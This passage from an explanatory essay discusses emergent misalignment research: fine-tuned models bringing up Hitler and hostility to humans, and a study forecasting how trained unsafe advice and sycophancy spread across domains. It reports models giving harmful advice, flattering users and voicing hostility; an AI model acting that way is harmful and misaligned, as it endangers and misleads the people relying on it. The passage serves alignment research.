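Few people foresaw emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to judge how surprising various possible results would be, including the real ones. According to Evans, whom Mowshowitz quotes, people found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Yudkowsky also said he would not have predicted the outcome. The idea that a character's opposite takes little information to specify was already two years old, so either few of these researchers believed it or it was too vague to suggest this result.

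Researchers can now forecast the spread of bad behaviour in a more limited way. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. For each pair of domains, the results followed roughly the same formula:

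Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in).

Here p_in is the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain and p_out is the rate in the other domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of domains. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, an in-domain rate of 50% would predict 31% in the other domain, and a rate of 90% would predict 61%.

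The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to four models and using it to predict the results for the fifth. R² measures how much of the variation a prediction explains, with 1 as a perfect score. Its median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement. There were exceptions. For example, when OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was trained on extreme sports, unsafe advice spread to medicine much less than expected from the other models.

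These smooth curves do not look like an on-off switch. Evans also found that misaligned answers gradually became more common during training, alongside insecure code. A sign could flip gradually if a model moved along a line from one end to the other, but that alone would not explain why different domains follow different curves.

Sycophancy spread even more readily than unsafe advice, with rates in other domains close to those in the training domain. Sycophancy is closer to exaggerated friendliness than to its opposite, so a character trait can spread widely without any change of sign.

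Mukherjee and colleagues also reduced the spread of unsafe advice by training only the last three layers of a model. β from medical advice to do-it-yourself repairs was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. β therefore depends partly on which layers are trained, so it can't be predicted from a description of the two characters alone. The formula also needs measurements from both domains before it can be used to forecast anything, so Betley and colleagues could not have used it to predict that a model trained on insecure code would bring up Hitler.
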